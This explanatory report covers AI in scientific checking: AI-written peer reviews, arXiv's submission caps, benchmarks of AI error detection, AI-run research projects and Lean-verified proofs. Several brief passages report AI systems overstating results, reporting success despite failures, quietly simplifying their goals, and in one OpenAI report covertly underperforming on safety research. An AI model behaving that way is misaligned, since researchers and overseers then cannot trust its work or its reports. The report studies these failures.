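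Having more reviewers does not necessarily mean that papers are read more carefully, since reviewers may use AI to write their reviews. For ICLR's 2026 conference, 18,054 reviewers submitted 76,139 reviews in two weeks. A detector classified about 21% of the reviews (roughly 16,000) as entirely AI-written and found signs of AI in more than half. At *Organization Science*, over 30% of referee reports showed some AI use.

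If each ICLR paper had four reviews and the AI-written reviews were distributed at random, about 61% of papers would have received at least one AI-written review, and about 20% two or more. These figures are rough because detectors make mistakes. They also group together very different uses of AI, including by reviewers who read the paper and used AI only to tidy the grammar of their reports.

A review written entirely by AI may still catch errors, and tests can measure how many. But the organisers believed they were getting a specialist's opinion, and they could have generated the AI review themselves in a few minutes. If two reviewers of the same paper use the same model, their agreement is also weaker evidence than it appears.

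Conferences and journals have different rules on reviewers' use of AI. The computer vision conference CVPR bans reviewers from using language models, while AAAI and NeurIPS added AI to their review processes in 2026. The *Journal of Finance* lets referees draft reports with AI if they check the facts and take responsibility. Elsevier, which publishes a rival finance journal, forbids reviewers to upload any part of a manuscript to an AI tool.

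### Papers made from public health data

Some weak papers follow a simple recipe. Anyone can download data on thousands of people's diets, blood tests and illnesses from public health surveys such as the US government's NHANES. An author chooses one measurement and one disease, tests whether they are correlated and has a language model write up the result.

Suppose a survey covers 200 measurements and 100 diseases. Pairing each measurement with each disease gives 20,000 possible papers. Even if none of the associations were real, about 1,000 would pass the usual 5% test for statistical significance. If an author submitted only those, every paper would report a false positive based on genuine data and a correct calculation. Redoing the analysis would not expose them, because the fault lies in how the author chose the associations.

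Editors can often recognise these formulaic papers. The publisher Frontiers rejected more than 12,000 manuscripts based on public health datasets in one year. A journal can reject such a paper for its design without checking whether the association it reports is real. This works only while the papers look alike. An AI system that varied the methods and gave each paper a plausible biological explanation would make screening much harder.

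### arXiv's limits on authors

arXiv has fewer ways to turn papers away than a journal. Its volunteer moderators check that a submission is a proper piece of research and belongs in the right category, but they don't referee it. Gault (2026) reported that they were having a hard time keeping up. The 40,363 submissions of September 2026 led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or more than one for every five papers.

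arXiv first restricted the papers that AI could write most easily. From 31 October 2025, its computer science section accepted review articles and position papers only with proof that they had passed peer review, as Singh (2025) notes. Such papers summarise or argue and need no new results.

In 2026 arXiv added a possible one-year suspension for authors who submit AI output without checking it, according to CERN Courier (2026). To impose it, arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to nonexistent papers or a leftover note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. The policy will therefore miss careless authors who delete such notes before submitting. A critic quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) also doubted that staff could enforce it at arXiv's scale.

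On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. Moderators used to restrict only people who submitted far more than anyone could plausibly write, but Boboris says AI has made it hard to tell how many that is. She calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. The limit covers all subjects and counts rejected papers, according to a summary by theHigherGeometer (2026). arXiv has also had a limit of three active submissions at a time since 2024.

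The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to the co-authors. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting. A group of five could still post ten papers a month.

arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October, a new record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, while the average increase over the previous two years was about 3% a month. So the limit had no visible effect on the total in its first month. One month is a weak test, because submissions vary with the season and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the limit.

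A simpler reason to expect little effect from the limit is that about 21,000 people posting two papers each could produce all 42,152 submissions, and far more people than that can use arXiv. The limit can stop one person from posting 20 papers a month, which may be worth doing for the moderators' sake, but it cannot do much about thousands of people who each post one more paper than they used to.

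Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, proposes changing the papers instead, by having authors add a "blueprint", a diagram that links each claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that a reviewer could check one link at a time. The author would do this once, and every later reader would benefit. Ma has built a prototype. An AI system could presumably fill in a convincing blueprint too, so reviewers would still have to check the links, although each check would be shorter.

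### A bottleneck, or a flood that journals can turn away?

Whether journals can absorb AI-written papers depends mostly on how many weak ones get past the editor. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts a year. The editor spends half an hour on each and sends 400 of them to three reviewers, who each spend five hours on a manuscript. The journal then receives 400 weak AI-written papers in addition to the original 1,000.

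| Share of the extra papers sent to reviewers | Editor's hours | Reviewers' hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| No extra papers | 500 | 6,000 |
| None of the 400 | 700 | 6,000 |
| 10% | 700 | 6,600 |
| 40%, the same as for other papers | 700 | 8,400 |

If the editor recognises all the weak papers, a 40% rise in submissions adds 3% to the total work. If the weak papers look like the others, reviewers need 40% more time. If reviewers don't have that time, good papers wait or go without proper review.

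Large publishers seem closer to the first case. Elsevier and Springer Nature have received far more manuscripts, while the number of articles they publish has grown by roughly 7% to 12% a year. Ma points out that reviewers can often form a first opinion of a paper's novelty and importance from its abstract and a figure, whereas checking its claims takes much longer. An editor can therefore reject many weak papers without checking their claims. The Frontiers rejections show that editors can reject large numbers of papers this way when the papers follow a pattern.

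The publishers' totals do not separate papers that an editor rejected in minutes from papers that took up three reviewers' time. Steady growth in published articles also does not show that quality has held up, because a journal with tired reviewers could publish the same number of papers and let more errors through. The evidence from *Organization Science* and the preprint study suggests that editors have more papers to sort and less reliable signs of quality to judge them by.

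Judging by these records, the strain is mainly in sorting papers. A shortage of capacity to check them fully is plausible but unproven. arXiv is the most obviously overloaded institution, but it does not check whether results are correct, so its overload is not direct evidence that verification is a bottleneck. Figures on how many papers editors reject without review, and how long the rest wait for a decision, would be more useful than another year of submission totals.

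Some checking has also moved to authors, and journal records do not capture it. Achim cites a survey in which 46% of scientists who said AI saved them time spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

Editors who reject papers with little scrutiny will turn away some good ones. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer judge papers by their writing may look at the author's reputation and university instead. That would most harm researchers from little-known institutions, including many of the non-native English speakers whom AI had helped to write more clearly.

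## Tests of how well people and AI systems check research

Reviewers look for errors in a paper and judge whether its evidence supports its conclusions and whether the result matters. A person or an AI system can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another. Few tests measure performance on more than one or two of them, and some of the largest measure only people's opinions of the reviews.

### Finding errors

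Researchers test error detection by giving reviewers papers with planted or known mistakes and counting how many they report. People do badly on such tests. *BMJ* reviewers found about 30% of the planted errors. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that only one of 79 human reviews at a machine-learning conference identified a flaw that experimenters had inserted.

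AI models were no better at first. In 2025, the best model found 21% of the errors in SPOT, a collection of papers whose mistakes had led to corrections or retractions. That figure, though still quoted, is out of date. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model on 29 errors in equations and proofs from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. With a single request, the model found 16. Google's tool, which divides a paper into parts and has the model study each at length, found 26, or 90%.

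Some of the rise from 21% reflects an easier test. SPOT's creators required exact keyword matches, while Google accepted any equivalent description of an error. Google also left out errors in images, which make up much of SPOT. The mistakes were already public, so the models' training data may have included some of them. The comparison between Gemini alone and the full tool is more reliable, because both were tested on the same papers and marked the same way.

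Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, avoided the memory problem by using papers that appeared after the models' training data ended. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. The errors involved mathematics, numbers, citations and general consistency, and ranged from subtle to blatant. The best of the twelve AI reviewers found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. Most systems had false-alarm rates below 10% on unaltered papers.

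Detection rates varied widely by model. When asked in one sentence for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's score to 37% but hardly changed GPT-5.5's. The same Gemini model had found 55% of the errors in Google's test, where it was looking specifically for errors. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the model, the instructions and the kind of error. Zubeldia and colleagues built one of the systems they tested, Skepthical, which came first in astrophysics and second in machine learning.

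For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 for about 30 cents a paper, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, for instance, Litvak had deleted the disclosures about registering plans in advance and reporting all measures.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers. Many of those that did not match a planted error may have been valid criticisms of the original work, so someone would have to read them to count the false alarms.

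Faulty reasoning may be harder to spot than a wrong number. *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion. The best system, which ran on a small model, listed 27% of these errors among the papers' weaknesses. It recorded some errors in its working notes but left them out of the final review. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two weaker models on 145 errors. They found 12% when asked for an ordinary review and 22% when told to verify the paper. Neither noticed any case where the text reversed a trend in the data.

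| Reviewer | Errors to find | Share found |
|---|---|---:|
| Average *BMJ* reviewer | Nine planted in each of three medical papers | about 30% |
| Best AI model in 2025 | Known errors in many fields (SPOT) | 21% |
| Google's tool, 2026 | 29 known errors in equations and proofs | 90% |
| Best AI system, 2026 | 177 planted in astrophysics papers | 71% |
| Best AI system, 2026 | 180 planted in machine-learning papers | 81% |
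| Best AI system, 2026 | 100 planted in psychology papers | 71% |
| Best AI system, 2026 | 115 planted errors in findings, results or conclusions | 27% |

In these tests, a human reviewer caught about 30% of the errors, while the best AI systems caught 70% or more. A leading AI system is probably now better than a typical reviewer at finding errors that can be detected from the paper itself. The papers and errors differ too much between tests for an exact ranking, and planted errors may not resemble the ones that authors really make. The tests mostly used models from the first half of 2026, so the strongest current models may do better.

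### Experts grade the criticisms

Tests that count planted errors do not measure the quality of the rest of a review. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 45 scientists spent 469 hours grading 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and the rest from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which had read the same version of each paper as the human reviewers. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. The study therefore measures how sound and important the criticisms were, but not how many errors the reviewers missed.

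For each paper, the scientists also chose the best and worst human reviewer.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92% | 48% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |

The AI systems were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored higher than the best human reviewer, and the other two systems did not differ significantly from that reviewer.

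A limit on the number of criticisms probably helped the AI systems. They could make at most five per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit and made nearly nine on average. A reviewer limited to five has reason to choose the strongest and leave out small corrections that would lower its average score. Kim, Yoon and colleagues instead regard the limit as a stricter standard for AI. The significance scores are also less certain than those for correctness, because when a second scientist graded the same criticism, the two agreed on its significance only 60% of the time.

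About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had made, and 82% of those were correct. But the AI reviewers had trouble with the customs of particular subfields, lost track of material spread over long papers and supplementary files, and exaggerated minor problems. Together, the three AI reviewers commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that the human reviewers had criticised. They made only 46% of the same points about those papers as the humans did, so an editor who replaced a human panel with AI would lose about half of the panel's criticisms.

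### AI reviews at two large conferences

At AAAI-26, an AI system reviewed all 22,977 main-track submissions that reached the full review stage. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that the reviewing took less than a day and cost under a dollar a paper. The system, which could run code and search the web, examined each paper in several stages, then criticised and revised its draft review. The conference labelled the reviews as AI-written. They gave no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

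The organisers received 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members, who rated human and AI reviews on nine qualities. AI reviews scored higher on six. Their largest advantage, 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2, was in identifying technical errors. Respondents also thought AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors themselves. Among committee members, 47% agreed the AI had found a concern that a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed it had overlooked something a human would probably have caught. Only 14% of committee members said an AI review had changed their view of a paper.

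The survey measured opinions of the reviews, and nobody checked whether the reported errors were real. Respondents volunteered and could see which reviews came from AI. Authors, who did not have to decide which papers to accept, were more enthusiastic than committee members. The pilot is still strong evidence that a conference can afford an AI review of every paper.

In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) ran a randomised experiment on its rules for reviewers' use of language models. One rule banned them, while the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to assess the paper or draft the review. From the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either rule, the organisers randomly chose 1,686 for review under the ban. They also randomly assigned one of the rules to each of 1,920 reviewers willing to work under either,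 and compared the two groups' reviews of the same 940 papers.

The rule made almost no difference to acceptance rates or scores. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of those under the rule that allowed some AI, with average scores of 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews were about 7% longer when some AI was allowed. Senior reviewers rated those reviews slightly higher in the comparison of papers, but not in the comparison of reviewers.

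Many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model, and 36.5% of the other reviewers admitted to at least one use that their rule did not allow. A detector classified 48% of the reviews from people randomly assigned to the ban as human-written, compared with 35% of those from people randomly assigned to the looser rule.

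The comparison of reviewers makes an average difference in scores of more than about 0.07 points unlikely, but the effect of AI use itself could be larger, because the rule did not change AI use in every review. If it changed AI use in only 13% of reviews, as estimated from the detector, the effect in those reviews could still be about half a point. If it changed 69%, as estimated from survey answers, the effect could be at most about a tenth of a point. The experiment is good evidence about a choice between these two rules, but it did not test whether reviewers with AI catch more errors, and it cannot show what would happen if AI did the judging.

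*AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared teams that assessed whether social science results could be reproduced. People working with AI did better than teams led by AI, but did not do better than teams without AI.

### Judging importance

In their finance and accounting study, Lu and colleagues separated correctness from importance. They asked GPT-4o to referee papers from 2024 finance conferences, scoring each for originality, significance, correctness and clarity, as well as overall. The model's training data ended too early to include the papers' publication outcomes. Lu and colleagues then waited to see which of 276 papers the three leading finance journals would publish within two years.

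A paper with an overall score one standard deviation higher was 44% more likely to appear in one of those journals, after allowing for the authors' reputations. Only the scores for correctness and clarity helped predict publication. Having the model first read a guide for referees that stressed importance did not make its scores for originality and significance predictive. The researchers found the same pattern in 41 accounting papers and with the newer GPT-5.

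Only 6.5% of the finance papers, about 18, reached the top journals, so the study could have missed a weak ability to judge importance. Publication also depends on what editors value, which may differ from what later proves useful. The papers had already been accepted at selective conferences, so few were obviously trivial. The result is solid evidence that these models' judgments of importance would not have helped an editor choose among good papers, but weaker evidence that AI cannot recognise importance at all.

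AI scores may be more useful for spotting weak papers in a more varied group. In *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, Georgantas (2026) used 300 ICLR submissions, half of which the conference had rejected, to test a commercial reviewing tool that he helped to present. The tool would score a randomly chosen accepted paper higher than a randomly chosen rejected one 82% of the time. The conference had rejected 90% of the lowest-scoring fifth and 18% of the highest-scoring fifth.

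Georgantas estimates that, at its normal acceptance rate, the conference would reject about 96% of the lowest-scoring fifth of submissions, compared with 73% of all submissions. Automatically rejecting that fifth would remove almost 4,000 of the nearly 20,000 papers, including about 170 that human reviewers would have accepted. Using the score to decide which papers need a quick second look would save less time but keep most of those 170.

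AI scores are less helpful for identifying the best papers. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), which covered another 300 ICLR submissions, models from OpenAI and Anthropic rated the papers chosen for oral presentation lower than human reviewers did. But people also disagree about which papers are outstanding, as the two NeurIPS committees did, so an AI system that fails to match one committee's favourites may be failing at a task that people cannot do consistently.

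Close agreement between average scores can also mislead. *Style over Substance?* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores were closer to the average human score than another human reviewer's were. A reviewer can achieve this by scoring every paper near the average, which is of little use to an editor. According to the study, such agreement also does not rule out a bias towards certain writing styles. By contrast, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, found that GPT-5 gave 50 ICLR papers an average score of 6.8, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers, but ranked them in a moderately similar order. Two other models gave even higher scores, and their rankings had no clear relation to the human ones.

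### Research that AI systems did themselves

When an AI system runs a research project, it has to judge its own results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Each model could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

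The overstatement matters more for checking than the low scores. Readers can easily use a modest result that is reported accurately, but if they trust an exaggerated report, they may build on something that barely works.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions that human researchers had studied without yet publishing their results. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers, who knew the problems well, rejected both of the resulting studies. Two studies are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that working code and a complete paper are weak evidence that the research is sound.

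*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a similar experience with older models. Three of four attempts at automated research failed. When an experiment proved difficult, the system tended to replace the original idea with something simpler, and it sometimes reported success despite obvious failures. The fourth produced a paper that a conference for AI authors accepted. One of the three AI reviewers gave it a "strong accept" and found no significant weaknesses, while the human reviewer gave it a lower score and listed several.

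Researchers also have to choose which ideas are worth pursuing. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton showed models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In a November rerun, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it (Wang, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Guessing on 92 pairs would usually give a score between 40% and 60%, so none of the models clearly did better than chance. The test covers only one field, but it supports the finance study's conclusion that models have improved more at finding errors than at judging importance.

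### The time that checking takes

Checking AI output also takes up the time of the scientists who ask for it. In a survey by Codreanu and colleagues (2026), 46% of those who saved time with AI spent over a quarter of that time on checking. A scientist who saves eight hours a week and spends a quarter of them on checking still gains six. By this measure, checking reduces the time AI saves but seldom uses up all of it.

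The scientists estimated these savings themselves, and such estimates are often too high. In METR's early 2025 study, people overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by an average of 40 percentage points (METR, 2026). In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025), 41 of 210 respondents who program said the tools they had tried did not save time. One explained that it takes longer to find the faults in someone else's code.

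The survey also measures time, not whether the checking catches errors. A scientist who approves a flawed analysis after ten minutes of checking has saved more time than one who finds the flaw after three hours.

AI might reduce the checking that authors leave to reviewers. Google let authors run its tool before they submitted papers to ICML and to STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science. Among authors who answered a survey, 35% at ICML and 12% at STOC said the tool had found a substantial gap in their theory, one that took more than an hour to fix. These figures probably overstate the benefit, since authors who found the tool useful were more likely to reply. Only 65% at ICML and 56% at STOC said its comments were mostly or entirely factual. Authors can usually dismiss a mistaken comment faster than a reviewer, because they know their own work.

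### When the checker resembles the author

Catalini and colleagues warned that AI checkers could be of little help with AI-written papers if they make the same mistakes as the AI systems that wrote the papers. The tests provide some evidence that AI reviewers judge papers similarly. In the *Nature* study, pairs of AI reviewers made similar criticisms 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs of people. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) also found less variety in AI reviews than in human ones at ICLR. Some of this overlap is harmless because it comes from reviewers correctly identifying the same flaw.

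Litvak's results are more encouraging, because adding more systems raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93. Together, the systems still missed seven errors. They would be expected to miss fewer than one if each missed errors independently of the others, so different models seem to share some blind spots, but not most.

None of these tests directly measures how well AI finds mistakes that AI authors make without noticing, because the planted errors were deliberate and the papers were mostly human work. Suppose 20 of 100 AI-written papers contain a serious error. An AI checker normally catches 70% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of sound papers, and people then examine every paper it flags. The second column assumes that half of the errors are of a kind that the checker and the AI authors are both prone to, and that the checker catches only 10% of those.

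| | No shared errors | Half of the errors shared |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flawed papers flagged | 14 | 8 |
| Sound papers flagged by mistake | 8 | 8 |
| Papers that people must examine | 22 | 16 |
| Flawed papers that get through | 6 | 12 |

In both cases, the checker leaves people far fewer than 100 papers to examine. But shared errors double the number of flawed papers that get through. They also leave people fewer papers to examine, so the checker looks more efficient even though it is less reliable. If readers treat every unflagged paper as verified, they will rely on more flawed work.

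A journal could find out which case it was in by having people thoroughly check a random sample of the papers the AI had approved. In the example, about 8% of the approved papers would be flawed in the first case and 14% in the second. Telling the two cases apart would take a few hundred checks, which a large publisher could manage but a small journal could not.

Checkers are also less likely to repeat an author's mistake if they use evidence from outside the model, an approach that formal proof takes furthest. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the same detailed instructions with and without tools for running code and doing algebra. In astrophysics, the tools raised the share of numerical errors it found from 79% to 91%, and of mathematical errors from 55% to 71%. Skepthical, a system that had to retrieve and read the cited papers, found 47% of the citation errors, while no other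 system found more than 27%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, perhaps because the models' training had covered that literature better.

More careful methods cannot remove every risk. AI vetting tools can be fooled (Ananya, 2026, *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*). OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so.

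AI checkers can probably take over much of the search for wrong numbers, faulty equations and inaccurate citations. People would then have to decide which of the AI's comments were right. The eleven systems in Litvak's main comparison made about 3,600 comments on ten papers, although many were probably duplicates. Software can merge the duplicates, but a person who knows the field may still have to settle the hardest disputes. An AI reviewer also cannot tell from a paper alone whether an experiment would give the same result again.

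### Papers that are easier to check

Ma, who proposed that authors add a "blueprint" linking their claims to their evidence, argues that better AI alone will not solve the problem. Careless authors can keep using cheap, unreliable systems even as the best ones improve. Better writing systems also let one person produce many more papers, each of which still needs its own check. The second argument looks weaker after AAAI-26, where a machine reviewed nearly 23,000 papers in a day. But Ma is right that such a review doesn't establish that a paper's claims are true.

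Ma's idea comes from formal mathematics, where teams divide a long theorem into a network of smaller claims for different people to work on. In an ordinary paper, the author turns a similar network into continuous text, and every reader has to reconstruct the network. Unwritten assumptions are especially hard to recover.

Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, would start this record while the research is still under way. They use "verification debt" for checks that researchers have not yet done on something they have already begun to rely on. An untested idea creates this debt once it shapes an experiment or supports another claim, but not while people treat it as a guess. They propose a shared map of questions, claims, sources, assumptions, tests and outcomes that would show whether a person or an AI system contributed each item and who has checked it.

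The map would also contain "decision gates". Suppose an AI system proposes that a protein causes a disease, and a team wants to design a drug around that claim. The gate would stay closed until the team had tested the claim or a named person had accepted the risk of going ahead without a test. If the claim later failed, the map would show everything that depended on it. Decision gates would address unsafe uptake more directly than faster refereeing could, because they control when people may use a result.

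Maintaining such a map takes work, and researchers under pressure could mark items as checked after only glancing at them. Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest that AI agents could do most of the recording while people decide what counts as verified. That would save time, but people's capacity to make those decisions is already scarce.

Neither proposal has trial evidence yet. Litvak's test gives one reason to expect some benefit, since all seven errors that every AI system missed were omissions. A missing statement is easy to overlook in continuous text, but in a structured paper it would leave an empty field. Researchers could test this by planting the same errors in ordinary and structured versions of a paper, giving each version to different reviewers, and comparing the errors they find and the hours they spend. They should also count the author's time preparing the structured version, because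 a format that saves three reviewers an hour each but takes the author ten more hours would make sense only for papers that many other people will rely on.

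## Mathematics in 2026: proofs checked by machine

Mathematicians already have the kind of structured paper that Ma wants for other sciences, in a format that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Before AI they seldom used it, because translating an ordinary proof into that format usually took much longer than writing the proof. In January 2025 Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Bill Gasarch, expected AI systems to do the translation soon. He wrote in *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025) that referees could then spend less time checking proofs and more time deciding whether a theorem deserved publication. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admitted that he had not imagined that AI would also find the proofs.

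Theoretical computer science is in the same position, since its results are also theorems. In these two fields, checking a result now takes only slightly more effort than producing one.

### How a proof checker works

A proof in Lean starts with a formal statement. The claim that two even numbers have an even sum looks like this:

`theorem even_sum (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) : Even (m + n)`

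The first bracket introduces two natural numbers (whole numbers from zero upwards), m and n. The next two brackets contain the assumptions that m is even and that n is even. The conclusion, that m + n is even, comes after the last colon. Lean's library separately defines a number as "Even" if it equals some number added to itself.

The proof starts from the fact that m and n are even, so m equals a + a for some number a, and n equals b + b for some number b. Their sum is (a + b) + (a + b), a number added to itself. A person or an AI system writes this argument as a few short commands. Lean expands them into a full derivation, in which each step applies a rule of logic, a definition or an earlier theorem.

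The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, then checks whether every step of the derivation follows. If an AI system had used a × b where the proof needs a + b, the kernel would reject the proof. The kernel rechecks whatever the AI system and the software that expands its commands produce, so people can rely on a 17-million-line proof that none of them has read without having to trust either one.

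They do have to trust the kernel, which is short enough for specialists to study and for other programmers to write their own versions. Breitner's formally verified checker serves the same purpose. Lean can also list the axioms behind a proof, which reveals any step the author assumed instead of proving.

### What people still have to check

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot tell whether that statement means what the mathematician intended.

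Subtraction is a simple example. In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another has to give a natural number, so Lean's designers set the result to 0 whenever the ordinary answer would be negative. Under this rule, 2 − 3 equals 0. Experienced users know the rule, but it can change the meaning of a statement that looks straightforward.

A shop might want proof that its software never sells more than it has in stock. A programmer writes the claim as "stock − sales is at least 0", using natural numbers. Lean will accept a proof at once, because subtracting natural numbers in Lean never gives a result below 0. The shop could have two lamps, sell three and still have a valid proof. Writing "sales are at most stock" instead, or using integers, which include negative numbers, would fix the problem.

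A theorem's assumptions can also contradict each other. If a theorem assumes a number that is both greater than 3 and less than 2, any conclusion follows, and the kernel will accept the proof.

A person therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it depends on, but not the proof. For a famous claim about whole numbers this takes little time, because the definitions come from a library that many people have used. It takes longer when an AI system has also written new definitions. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026) reports that AI agents make different choices from people when they translate proofs into a form a machine can check. It cites a paper on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which argues that a Lean check of an AI translation does not guarantee that the proof in ordinary language is correct. A reader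 who studies only the ordinary-language version may learn an argument that no machine has checked.

### One result, from discovery to explanation

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 shows how these kinds of checking work together. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of finding out whether any choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition involves three variables, as in "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With n variables there are 2^n combinations to try. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every method must take at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed number c above zero. Faster methods might make c smaller, but adding some fixed number of variables would always double the work.

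An internal Claude model found a method that breaks this limit on 16 October, with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). OpenAI was the first to announce a refutation, on 26 October, and Anthropic released its paper soon afterwards. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), which Fortnow wrote that week, gives the running time of OpenAI's method. Leaving out smaller factors, it is

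2^(k × n × log log n / √(log n))

where k is a constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c, and the hypothesis is false.

The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. If k is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the fraction equals 1 for a problem with 65,536 variables, so the method is no better than trying every combination. It falls to one half at 2^256 variables, a number with 78 digits. Fortnow predicts that no version of the method will ever beat the programs that engineers already use for such problems.

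Both companies had Lean proofs. OpenAI's proves a slightly weaker bound than its paper does, but that bound still refutes the hypothesis. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) pointed out that, according to Anthropic's paper, AI models wrote the company's Lean proof and other copies of the same models reviewed it. The models also compared the Lean proof with the printed one. Relying on copies is a fair criticism of that comparison, because they could all miss the same discrepancy, but it does not affect the steps of the formal proof, which Lean's kernel checked.

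Human explanations followed quickly. By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof, giving up the best possible bound to make the idea clearer. Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's to anyone wanting to understand the result. OpenAI also arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to verify and study its proof. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes an 18-page elementary proof that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted about a month after the announcement. Mazor and Pass wrote that the main ideas were their own but that they had used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore possible constructions. By the time their proof appeared, Siggy (2026), a blogger with a doctorate in physics, had outlined the argument for general readers in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*.

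These later proofs make the result more certain and easier to understand, because they reach the same conclusion by arguments that specialists wrote for human readers. When Anthropic posted its paper on the preprint site Hexagon, it carried the label "Human understanding: some parts". A month later, people understood more about the result than that label indicated, though not necessarily more about Anthropic's proof.

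The refutation also removed the support for many other theorems. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that various problems have no fast solution, such as finding a group of k people in a network who all know one another. Gasarch had just published a book on such results. The conclusions may still be true, but they now need other arguments. The affected results were easy to trace because researchers had stated in their papers that they assumed the hypothesis. Celik and Al-Hashimi's proposed maps of claims and assumptions would give other sciences a similar record.

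### Hundreds of results at once

The 3-SAT result received plenty of expert attention, but most AI-generated theorems will not. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems (Fortnow, *Open No More*, 2026). The company had tried its model on about 4,000 problems, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), a success rate of about 9%. The model used roughly three hours of computing for each problem it solved. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is hard to find an approximation even slightly better than the standard one.

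Only some of the results came with Lean proofs. A manuscript on the Hodge Conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, was retracted because of a sign error. Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step in a formal proof. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports general agreement that the release ranged from Fields Medal-level work to false claims. It also says that trust is "migrating from the referee to the Lean compiler", but manuscripts without formal proofs still needed human referees.

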